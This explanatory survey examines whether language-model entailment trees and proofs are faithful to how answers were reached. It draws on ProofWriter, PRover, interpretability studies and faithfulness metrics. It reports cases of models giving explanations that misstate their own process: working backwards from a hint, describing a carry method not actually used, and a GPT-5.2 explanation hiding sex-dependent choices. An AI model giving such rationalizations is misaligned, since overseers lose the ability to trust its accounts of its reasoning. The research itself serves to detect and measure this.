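# Whether generated entailment trees are post-hoc rationalizations of answers already chosen

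## What an entailment tree is and how it can relate to an answer

An entailment tree is a proof written in ordinary sentences. It starts with stated facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions and ends with the statement being proved. Since about 2020, researchers have trained and prompted language models to output such trees along with their answers, so that a person or another program can check an answer by checking the steps that support it. The benefit depends partly on how the model produced the tree. The model may have chosen its answer in some other way and then written a tree to justify it, which would make the tree a post-hoc rationalization.

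*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition. The leaves of the tree are sentences from a given stock of facts, and the inner nodes are intermediate conclusions that the model writes. The root is the hypothesis, usually a question and its proposed answer rewritten as one statement. Each step is a single inference from a node's children to the node, and a tree is valid when the children of every such node entail it. Entailment here means whatever "a person would typically infer" from the children. To train models to generate these trees, Dalvi and colleagues had annotators build EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Each tree took about twenty minutes.

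### Generating text one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A decoding procedure then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by probability (sampling). The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. When the output is reasoning followed by an answer, the model generates one sequence of steps and then predicts the answer conditioned on that sequence, as *CausalFlip* (2026) describes for free-form reasoning text.

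*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) puts this as a formula. With Q for the question, T for the tree and A for the answer, it reads:

P(T, A | Q) = P(T | Q) × P(A | T, Q)

Each factor is a product of one probability per token. The last factor is conditioned on Q as well as T, so the tree can influence the answer, but the model can also compute the answer from the question alone. The same joint probability also equals P(A | Q) × P(T | A, Q), so the algebra alone doesn't show whether the answer depends on the tree or the tree depends on the answer. The order of generation determines which product the model computes as it writes.

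Writing one token at a time also does not rule out computing further ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on the internal activity of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model while it completed a rhyming couplet. The researchers found that the concept "rabbit" was active as a candidate for the rhyme before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A model that can have a line's last word ready before writing the line might also have an answer ready before writing a proof.

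### The RuleTaker task and the Charlie example

Much of the evidence about trees comes from an artificial task in which what follows from what is beyond dispute. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) designed it in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to test whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could learn to apply rules stated in English. A program generates a small random theory in logical notation, with one to sixteen facts and one to nine rules. It derives everything that follows, records the proofs, picks statements to ask about, and translates the theory and statements into English with simple templates. The model receives the theory and one statement and must label the statement true or false. The original task makes the closed-world assumption, so any statement that the theory does not prove counts as false. Each question also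 has a depth, the length of the chain of inferences it requires, which ranges from zero for a fact stated in the theory to five. The task is called RuleTaker, after the models that Clark and colleagues trained on it.

Those models output only a label. One of them, trained on questions up to depth three, labelled 98.5% of the depth-three test questions correctly. Clark and colleagues left open whether this amounts to reasoning, but the result shows that a network can answer such questions correctly without generating a tree.

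*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) extended the task so that the model outputs a proof as well as a label, and added an open-world variant with a third label, "unknown". For each provable statement, the data include gold proofs, the correct derivations against which the researchers score the model's proof. Some of the harder questions have more than 3,000 gold proofs. A gold proof records what follows from the theory and contains no information about how any particular model arrived at its label.

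Their opening illustration concerns someone called Charlie. The theory states that Charlie is blue and that Charlie is big. It also contains the rules that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that big and young people are quiet. The statement to judge is "Charlie is quiet". A few further sentences, for instance that Erin is young and Dave is white, play no part in the proof, which has three steps:

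| Step | Children | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie is blue; blue people are kind | Charlie is kind |
| 2 | Charlie is kind; kind people are young | Charlie is young |
| 3 | Charlie is young; Charlie is big; big and young people are quiet | Charlie is quiet |

As an entailment tree, the proof has five leaves (two facts and three rules), two intermediate conclusions ("Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young") and the root "Charlie is quiet". Tafjord and colleagues draw the rules as nodes between the facts instead of as leaves, but the proof is the same. "Dave is quiet" has no tree because nothing follows from Dave being white. It counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown in the open-world variant.

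### Writing a tree as a line of text

A language model outputs a string, so a tree has to become a line of text before a model can generate one. ProofWriter's format starts at the root:

`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

Each step starts with "#", followed by the rule, a percent sign, the rule's conclusion, and then its premises, with "&" when there are two. Rule 18 yields conclusion 1 (Charlie is quiet) from fact 5 (he is big) and conclusion 2 (he is young). Rule 12 yields conclusion 2 from conclusion 3 (he is kind), which rule 11 yields from fact 16 (he is blue). A list at the end of the line gives the three conclusions in English.

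EntailmentBank's format runs the other way, from the leaves up. In that notation the same tree would read:

`fact16 & rule11 -> int1: Charlie is kind; int1 & rule12 -> int2: Charlie is young; int2 & fact5 & rule18 -> hypot`

Here "hypot" stands for the hypothesis. More recent systems keep the leaves-first order. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) prompt five current language models for an ordered list of derivations and a verdict of true, false or uncertain. Each derivation may cite only the premises and earlier derivations.

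A model generates from left to right, so the format determines which parts of the proof can depend on others. In the root-first line, the model writes the final rule and its conclusion before anything about Charlie being blue or kind. ProofWriter also outputs "None" for a statement without a proof, so the first symbol already shows whether there will be a proof. In the leaves-first line, the intermediate conclusions come before the root, so the root can in principle depend on them.

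### Three causal pictures

Suppose a model receives the Charlie theory and prints the three steps, leaves first, followed by the word "True". At least three different processes could have produced this output.

One possibility is that the tree produces the answer. The model derives that Charlie is kind, writes that down, uses it to derive that he is young, and takes its answer from the last step. If it had derived in the second step that Charlie is not young, its answer would have changed.

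The model may instead arrive at "True" directly, as the label-only RuleTaker models did, and then generate a tree of steps that lead to it. In that case, altering a written step would not change the answer. If the answer were changed to "False", the model would generate a different tree to support it, quite possibly one with a false step.

The answer and the proof may also come separately from the same hidden computation. The network would process the theory into an internal state, then produce the answer by one route and the proof by another. The two agree when both routes work, but if one fails, a correct answer may appear with a broken proof, or a good proof with a wrong answer.

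The last two accounts are harder to tell apart if "the answer" means an internal state and not a printed word, since that state then gives rise to both the printed answer and the tree. They still differ in that a tree built towards an answer will tend to support it even when the answer is wrong, whereas nothing makes a tree and an answer agree if they are produced by separate routes. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws similar diagrams for chain of thought, the free-form reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It calls the case where the reasoning determines the answer a causal chain. Its "common cause" case roughly covers the other two accounts. In that case, the answer is connected to the prompt but not to the reasoning, and the reasoning text explains a "latent belief" that the model already had.

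All three accounts can produce identical text on the Charlie question. Bao and colleagues point out that an answer disconnected from the reasoning is hard to detect from the response unless the two contradict each other. Telling the accounts apart therefore requires an experiment that changes part of the process and observes whether the rest changes accordingly.

If the model produced "True" before the tree, the printed tree cannot have caused that answer, but the model may still have reached the same intermediate conclusions internally. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they found that it represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". Replacing that representation with one of California changed the output to "Sacramento". An explanation that mentioned Texas would therefore have described a real step, even if the model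 wrote it after the answer.

The same research found something close to each picture within one family of models. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out reasoning whose intermediate step, the root of 64, also appeared in its internal activity. When given a hard cosine to compute and a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it. After adding 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one, but internally it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate computation of the last digit. These are single cases, and the researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Still, the cases make it hard to maintain that any one picture holds for every explanation a model writes.

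Mixtures are also likely, because each token a left-to-right model generates can depend on all the tokens before it, so both the question and the reasoning can influence the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Correlation or Causation* that actual behaviour is "most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining". Based on which experimental changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, they classified GPT-4 as a causal chain on three-digit multiplication and as a common cause on nine-digit addition. These labels are coarse, since "causal chain" means only that corrupting the reasoning had a detectable effect and planting a wrong suggestion in the prompt did not. A mixture could also occur within a single tree. On the Charlie question, a model might lean towards "True" from the start, write steps 1 and 2 with no effect on that leaning, and become certain only at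 step 3.

### What "already chosen" can mean

A post hoc tree is one written after the answer was chosen, and the literature uses this idea in three senses.

The answer may come before the proof in the output. All-At-Once, the single-pass version of ProofWriter, generates the label and then the proof, so the proof is conditioned on the label. Or the answer may be given in the input, as in EntailmentBank, where the model receives the hypothesis and only has to generate the tree.

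The remaining sense concerns the model's internal state. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call an answer "pre-committed" if the model has determined it before its reasoning text begins. They look for such answers with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the answer from the network's internal activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) apply the same technique to a model's decision whether to call an external tool, and report that they could sometimes predict the decision before the first token of reasoning.

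A system's format shows whether the answer was printed or supplied before the tree. Internal commitment has to be measured, and it comes in degrees. If a probe predicts the answer well, information about the answer is present, but a later step might still overturn it. An answer can come first in any of these three senses without having shaped the tree. For example, All-At-Once might have written the same proof that Charlie is quiet if it had never printed "True".

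### Four views

One view is that models fit their trees to answers they already have, so a tree may show why an answer is right without showing how the model reached it. A second view is that a tree written before the answer guides it, because the model generates every token of the answer with the tree in its context. A third, more demanding view is that only an architecture that computes the answer solely from the displayed steps can guarantee that the tree guides the answer. Tafjord and colleagues claim that a second, iterative version of ProofWriter works this way. A fourth view is that a checkable tree is useful whatever its origin. This is consistent with the approach of Canoğlu and Qara, who send each step to a theorem prover and explicitly do not assume that the steps it accepts reflect the model's internal reasoning.

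## Faithfulness, plausibility and validity

An entailment tree is valid when every node follows from its children, plausible when people find it convincing, and faithful when it accurately represents how the system reached its answer. A reader can judge validity and plausibility from the text alone, but not faithfulness, because even a tree with valid steps may not be what the model used to reach its answer.

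### Three versions of the Charlie tree

Imagine a model that takes a shortcut on RuleTaker questions. It answers "True" if the person meets at least one condition of a rule with the right conclusion. Charlie is big, and big and young people are quiet, so the model answers that Charlie is quiet, which happens to be correct. It might then print any of these trees:

| Tree | Steps |
|---|---|
| Full proof | The three steps given earlier: blue → kind → young, then young and big → quiet |
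| Shortcut tree | Charlie is big; big and young people are quiet → Charlie is quiet |
| Gapped tree | Charlie is blue; kind people are young → Charlie is young. Charlie is young; Charlie is big; big and young people are quiet → Charlie is quiet |

The full proof is valid and easy to accept, but it is unfaithful, because the model did not use the fact that Charlie is blue to reach its answer. The shortcut tree is faithful to this model but invalid, because the rule requires Charlie to be young as well as big. Few readers would find it convincing. The gapped tree contains only true statements and ends with the right answer, so a hurried reader may accept it, but its first step is invalid because nothing in it connects being blue with being kind.

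Real systems also produce convincing trees with bad steps. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) describe a system that answers a question by searching for the best-supported candidate answer. They examined 51 questions where the system's proofs led to a wrong answer but the underlying model had answered correctly when asked directly. They attributed 47% of these failures to faulty reasoning. In one proof, the system concluded that strawberries often have seeds inside, because fruits often do and a strawberry is a kind of fruit.

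A tree can be valid even if its leaves are false. If a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs, it follows that a rabbit has six legs. Tafjord and colleagues reserve "valid chain of reasoning" for trees whose leaves are also true, which logicians would call sound. They also concede that the usual test of entailment, what a person would typically infer, is imprecise. For science questions, this test makes validity similar to plausibility. In RuleTaker, where a program derives what follows, the two are clearly distinct.

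### What "faithful" means in papers on trees

In work on hallucination, "faithfulness" often means that the output matches the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sense from faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Papers on entailment trees mostly use something like the second sense, but they differ on which process a tree has to represent.

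Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs of the iterative ProofWriter faithful because they consist of inference steps that the model took. This version generates one conclusion at a time and adds it to the theory before generating the next. Its proof is therefore evidence that the model generated "Charlie is kind" before "Charlie is young". They do not call the proofs of All-At-Once faithful, and describe each as "a post hoc generated string of symbols". As a partial remedy, they ask the model about each step of such a proof separately. A "yes" shows that the model accepts the step, but not that it used the step to reach its answer.

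Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) argue in *FaiRR* that even the iterative version doesn't ensure faithfulness, by which they mean that the proof step causes the inference. It writes each conclusion before the rule and facts that support it, and it can read the whole theory as it does so, so other sentences may have influenced the conclusion. Their own system selects a rule and some facts and passes only those to the component that writes the conclusion. This design supports the claim that "Charlie is young" came from the cited sentences alone. It doesn't explain why the system selected those sentences, since the component that selects the rule reads the full theory and the statement to be judged.

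In the Entailer paper, Tafjord and colleagues define a faithful chain as one from which the answer follows, and a truthful chain as one that reflects the system's own beliefs. Read literally, this definition of "faithful" describes a logical relation, and the full proof about Charlie would meet it even if the model had used the shortcut. Their experiments rely on a stronger sense, in which a proof is faithful because the system always selects the answer with the highest-scoring proof. This supports the claim about selection that the system would have given a different answer if another candidate's proof had scored higher. That no longer always held when they let the system choose a direct answer if it was more confident in that, and the chosen answer was not the one with the best proof on 16.8% of the questions in one test set and 14.2% in another.

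In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe REFLEX, a system that collects a language model's true/false judgments on related statements and uses a constraint solver to remove contradictions before choosing an answer. They call the resulting explanation faithful to the overall system's prediction, but make no claim about reasoning inside the language model. A user can learn that the solver rejected an answer because it conflicted with two stronger judgments, but not why the model made those judgments. In one example, the model judged it true that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle, but false that heating ice leaves a puddle. The solver reversed the last judgment, so the final explanation is accurate for REFLEX but would have been inaccurate for the model alone.

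### Why reference trees and user studies measure something else

The most widely used argument for keeping the standards separate comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to train or score a system against. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg single out systems that learn to write explanations from human examples, which is how models trained on EntailmentBank learn to write trees. Such training favours text that resembles what people write, but does not guarantee that the text is faithful.

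They raise a related objection to reference answers, which express what people think a model should have done. A faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. The usual metric for RuleTaker proofs has this problem. Tafjord and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues both give credit only if a proof exactly matches a gold proof. If the model used the shortcut, the full proof about Charlie still earns full marks, while the shortcut tree, which is faithful, earns none. ProofWriter's results also suggest that proof accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness. Under the closed-world assumption, All-At-Once got 97.2% of proofs right and the iterative version 95.4%, although the developers say only the iterative proofs are faithful. The iterative version did better on proofs deeper than any in its training data, but that is evidence of better generalization rather than faithfulness.

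User studies have the same limitation. For Entailer, Tafjord and colleagues asked six annotators to compare 100 of its proofs with explanations from Macaw, a question-answering system that writes free-form explanations. The annotators preferred Entailer's proofs in 57% of cases and Macaw's explanations in 23%. They judged whether the conclusion followed, whether the premises were true and relevant, and whether the explanation added anything new. None of these questions concerns how a system chose its answer. The argument that Entailer is faithful depends on its rule for selecting answers, not on which explanations annotators prefer.

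Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for its output, but in fact highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. A tree generator could be useful in the same way if its trees merely tended to look worse when the answer was wrong.

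A convincing explanation is even weaker evidence of faithfulness when it comes from a large language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but "questionably faithful". It cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, and attributes this partly to training for coherent, helpful text and partly to models' tendency to agree with the user. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tested faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that affected the answer. On medical questions, some explanations misreported which evidence had influenced the model.

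### What tests of faithfulness assume

If ratings and reference trees are unsuitable, a test has to rely on the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use, without endorsing them.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption is doubtful for proofs. One program could work forwards from the facts about Charlie and another backwards from "Charlie is quiet", and both could answer every question correctly. Different explanations would then be appropriate.

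According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If renaming Charlie left the answer unchanged but produced a tree with different rules, that would be evidence that the trees are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are better at disproving faithfulness than proving it, since proof would require checking a very large number of inputs.

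Under the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. This justifies testing an explanation by deleting the parts it marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. For the full proof, deleting "Charlie is blue" should change the answer and deleting "Dave is white" should not. But independence fits proofs poorly, because Charlie's size matters only if he is also young.

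Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations on two runs with the same input, and removing a comma can change its prediction. Models may also ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. Some still predict a text's sentiment after researchers have deleted every word that expresses it. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an explanation attributes the prediction to words whose removal makes no difference, the explanation may be unfaithful. These problems don't make behavioural tests worthless, but they are a reason to repeat runs and include control edits.

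Given the weakness of these assumptions, Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will probably find one. They therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn." For trees, the useful result would be a rate, such as how often a given model's trees are faithful on three-step questions.

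### Predicting the model from its explanation

One way to measure how faithful an explanation is is simulatability, or whether the explanation lets someone predict the model's output. In the Charlie case, suppose someone changes "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is white". A reader of the full proof would expect the answer to become "False", because the first step no longer works. But the model with the shortcut would still answer "True", as a reader of the shortcut tree would predict.

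Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question from the same dataset, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

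NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much a model's explanations help predictors guess its answers, as a share of the possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve.

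Any sensible account of the question could also improve prediction, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence against the view, which Herrewijnen and colleagues endorse, that models have no access to the process behind their outputs. Still, the substitutes achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the predictive value did not require such access. A post-hoc rationalization can score well if it describes the pattern of the model's decisions, even if it played no part in producing them. Mayne and colleagues caution that their metric describes average cases and depends on the choice of related questions.

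### The missing ground truth

An objection to all of these tests is that nobody can observe the true explanation to check them against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness and that validating them remains an open problem.

One reply is to create cases where the true explanation is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts stored in models. A model edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and one edited to treat her as a lawyer should both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good metric should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the edit. They tested seven metrics, including simulatability and several that corrupt the written reasoning, on four tasks. All seven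 metrics often failed to beat random guessing.

This answers the objection in principle but casts doubt on the existing metrics. The result is limited because the main experiments used two fairly small models and usually made the edit by stating the altered fact in the prompt. The researchers also constructed the explanations themselves to fit the edits, so if a model ignored an edit, the supposedly faithful explanation would be wrong.

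Another reply is to claim faithfulness only for a process that people can inspect. Kassner and colleagues can check an explanation from REFLEX against the solver's record, because the solver is ordinary software. The record provides a ground truth for the system's final choice, but it does not explain the language model's contribution.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to whether explanations help people make decisions and take action. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness.

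## The case that proofs and answers are computed separately

In synthetic rule tasks, a program can check both the answer and the proof, which gives indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. If the model took its answer from its proof, a wrong proof should usually lead to a wrong answer. So if a model's answers are right far more often than its proofs, it probably gets many of those answers some other way.

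### PRover's three classifiers

In the first system to output proofs for RuleTaker questions, the answer could not depend on the proof. *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes three small classifiers that share one encoder, the pretrained transformer RoBERTa. The encoder turns the theory and the question into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token and one that summarizes the whole input. The answer classifier receives only the summary vector and outputs true or false. The node classifier averages the token vectors of each sentence and predicts whether that fact or rule belongs in the proof. The edge classifier compares the vectors of two sentences and predicts whether the proof should connect them. An optimization program then assembles the most probable connections into a proof.

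PRover is trained to minimize the sum of its three classifiers' errors, but its answer classifier receives no output from the node and edge classifiers. On the Charlie theory, PRover could therefore omit the rule that kind people are young from its proof and still label "Charlie is quiet" true.

PRover answered 99.3% of the depth-5 test questions correctly, but only 65.1% of its proofs matched a gold proof. Across all depths of this test, PRover answered 99.3% of questions correctly and a model with only the answer classifier answered 99.2%, so learning to write proofs made almost no difference to answer accuracy. PRover also needed less training data to answer than to prove. After training on 10,000 examples, it answered 87.1% of questions correctly but got both the answer and the proof right on only 42.7%.

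Saha and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers and proofs as consistent, because full accuracy, the share of questions with both a right answer and a right proof, equals proof accuracy. At depth 5, both are 65.1%, so a right proof almost always came with a right answer. But answer accuracy was 99.3%, so on 34.2% of the questions the answer was right and the proof was wrong. The match between full accuracy and proof accuracy is also weak evidence of consistency, because nearly all the answers were right whether or not the proof was. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, full accuracy would still be 64.6% (0.993 × 0.651).

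The remaining half a percentage point is evidence that the classifiers tended to fail on the same questions. PRover answered about 14 of the 2,003 depth-5 questions wrongly. If the errors were unrelated, roughly nine of those 14 questions would have had a correct proof, but the reported scores allow at most two. The answer classifier gets no input from the proof, so the most likely reason is the shared encoder. When it represents a theory badly, both outputs get worse.

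Proof training also improved the encoder for harder questions. When Saha and colleagues trained PRover and the answer-only model on just the questions that require no inference, PRover's answers were 15 percentage points more accurate across all depths. PRover produces its answer and its proof separately, from the same encoder output.

### Right answers followed by wrong proofs

All-At-Once, the single-pass version of ProofWriter, is much larger than PRover, with 11 billion parameters. Both systems answered 99.3% of the same depth-5 questions correctly, but 86.4% of All-At-Once's proofs were right, 21 points higher than PRover's proof accuracy.

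All-At-Once prints its label first, so the proof cannot have influenced it. Its most striking results come from questions that are harder than its training data. Tafjord and colleagues trained it on questions up to depth 3 and tested it up to depth 5. In the open-world variant, it scored as follows:

| Depth | Right answers | Correct proofs | Correct proofs that the model could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
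| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 16.4% |

These scores do not directly show how often a right answer came with a wrong proof, but they do set a minimum. The right answers divide into those with a correct proof and those without one. The first group cannot be larger than the total number of correct proofs, so at depth 5:

share with a right answer but no correct proof ≥ 93.7% − 35.1% = 58.6%

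Between 58.6% and 64.9% of the questions were answered correctly without a correct proof. The lower figure assumes that every correct proof came with a right answer, and the upper figure is the share of all questions without a correct proof. At least 62.5% of the right answers therefore had no correct proof.

The size of this gap depends heavily on training. When Tafjord and colleagues trained a version on questions up to depth 5, it answered every open-world question at that depth correctly and got 91.4% of the proofs right, which lowers the minimum to 8.6%. In the closed-world variant, training to depth 3 gives a minimum of 45.5%, because the answers were also worse.

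The last column counts the correct proofs in which the model accepted every step when asked about each one separately. More than half of the correct depth-5 proofs failed this test. A proof can cite the right facts and rules and still fail, because the model also has to write out the intermediate conclusions. For example, it might correctly cite the rule that blue people are kind, but write "Charlie is young" as the conclusion. When asked whether the cited sentences imply that Charlie is young, it would answer no. Tafjord and colleagues point out that a proof that the model cannot verify is not necessarily wrong. Still, the model answered at least 77.3% of the depth-5 questions correctly without producing a correct proof whose steps it all accepted.

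Many of these proofs also fail as rationalizations. The model had already printed the right label and only had to find steps that led to it, but it usually could not. This suggests that judging a statement and writing a derivation are partly separate abilities, and the second generalizes worse to deeper questions.

### Proofs written before the answer

PRover and All-At-Once can't be used to test what happens when the proof comes first. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) studied this order in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, using puzzles about family relations. In one story, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother. The model has to work out how Florence is related to Betty. It writes a proof and then a separate answer sentence, so the answer can depend on the proof.

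They trained models on five kinds of output:

- A short proof contains only the necessary steps and works forward from the story. It first establishes that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, then that Florence is her granddaughter.
- A reversed short proof has the same steps in the opposite order, so its first step already states that Florence is Betty's granddaughter.
- A long proof derives new facts from the known ones until it reaches the answer, including facts that the answer does not need.
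- A reversed long proof lists those steps from last to first.
- In the no-proof setting, the model writes "none" where the proof would be.

The training puzzles required one, three or five proof steps, and the test puzzles between one and nine. Reversed proofs generally gave more accurate answers than forward proofs, but the proofs were less often valid. Gontier and colleagues attribute this to the first step being the easiest to get right. In a reversed proof, that step contains the answer, and the model can copy it into the answer sentence even if the later supporting steps are wrong. The answer is also easier to locate, because its position depends only on the length of the story, whereas in a forward proof it also depends on the length of the proof.

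The reversed format therefore produced right answers with invalid proofs even though the proof was printed first. The important factor is whether the answer comes before the steps that are supposed to support it. ProofWriter's root-first notation also puts the answer before those steps.

On stories written in simple template sentences, the models that wrote no proof tended to answer best. Gontier and colleagues warn that models may therefore generate proofs "in a decoupled way" from the computation of the answer, which could give users a false sense of explainability. But the no-proof models were trained separately. Their success shows that a network can solve these puzzles without writing a proof, but a network that does write one may still use it.

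Two other findings suggest that the proof-writing models did use their proofs. Gontier and colleagues propose that these models' answers may have been worse because their proofs were often invalid, and an invalid proof can only harm an answer that depends on it. When the researchers supplied the true proof, these models overtook the no-proof model on puzzles no longer than those in training. But the supplied proof contained the answer, so the model only had to copy it, which makes this result weaker evidence. On longer puzzles, the models often failed to copy it. All of these results come from networks with 2.5 or 3.5 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

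Larger models have also written wrong proofs before right answers. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on the rules of invented board games, where some rules conflict and stated preferences determine which one prevails. The models included T5, fine-tuned to write the proof and then the label, and versions of Google's PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers checked by hand the proofs from 50 examples in which it had correctly labelled a statement as proved or disproved, and found that the proofs were often wrong. The problem was mildest for a PaLM model adapted by training only its prompt, and more severe for the fine-tuned model and for a model shown only a few examples.

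One of the games shows how this can happen. A frog has more money than a lion and a dog combined, so one rule implies that it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. Under a second rule, which takes priority, anything that attacks those fields does not build there. A complete proof must show that the second rule does not apply. A proof that overlooks it is wrong but still ends in the right label. If the model also overlooked the rule in its reasoning, the proof would accurately describe bad reasoning and would not come from a separate computation.

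### Shortcuts to the right answer

Research on shortcuts shows that a model can reach the right answer without working through a proof, so it could compute the two separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an earlier transformer that outputs only a label, on logic problems much like RuleTaker's. For some problems, they chose facts and rules at random and computed which statements were true. For others, they first decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, so a model that had learned to reason should do well on problems from either.

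BERT scored at least 95.5% at every depth on problems generated by the same method as its training data. On problems generated by the other method, its accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6 in one direction and 53.0% at depth 2 in the other, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on a mixture of the two helped at first, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the second method to allow more alternative proofs.

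Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical features that correlate with the label. The simplest is the number of rules. A statement is more likely to follow from a theory with more rules, and in one of their datasets most statements were true once a problem had more than 40. A model can therefore beat chance by counting rules and ignoring their content. The correlation follows from the logic of these problems, in which adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. Countless other features also correlate with the label, so removing them all from the training data would be hard.

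However, a transformer can derive an answer properly inside its layers instead of using a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues showed this by setting BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one round of inference. This network solved every problem up to depth 10 without writing any steps, although ordinary training did not find this solution. Good answers with bad proofs could therefore come from sound hidden reasoning, shortcuts or both.

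A model trained to write out its proofs can still use shortcuts. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, added proofs to the same problems and trained a model called WP-BART to write a whole proof ending in true or false. Its accuracy still depended on how the problems were generated. After training on problems from the second method, it scored 93.9% on problems from that method and 80.6% on problems from the first. It also predicted "false" too often on deeper problems, apparently because false statements were more common at greater depths in its training data.

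A second system, which generated one rule at a time and let a symbolic program apply it, scored above 99.8% on every combination. Enström and colleagues analysed only this system's individual proof steps, so their results do not show whether WP-BART's shortcuts led to right answers with wrong proofs. They do show that a model can print a proof before its answer and still give an answer that partly follows surface statistics.

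### Results from newer models

Current models do better than the low scores of 2020 suggest. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on problems in Prolog, a programming language built on facts and rules. In one comparison, four open-weight models averaged 97.8% at depth 4. GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed high up to depth 16. But the mismatch between answers and reasoning reappears on much longer problems.

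At depth 22, the typical problem is 62,000 tokens long. Each problem has one version in which the query is provable and another in which a changed fact makes it unprovable. GPT-5.5 correctly labeled 84 of 100 unprovable queries as unprovable, but the summary of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21, the summary gave other facts as the reason, though these could be proved. In 15 it gave a vague or incomplete argument, and in 14 it gave only the answer. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.5's full reasoning, so the missing fact may have appeared there but not in the summary.

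DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning the researchers had, did worse. It identified the correct missing fact in only 11% of its 91 right answers on unprovable queries. It also called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable, which suggests that its right answers came from a tendency to answer "unprovable" on long problems, not from a successful search.

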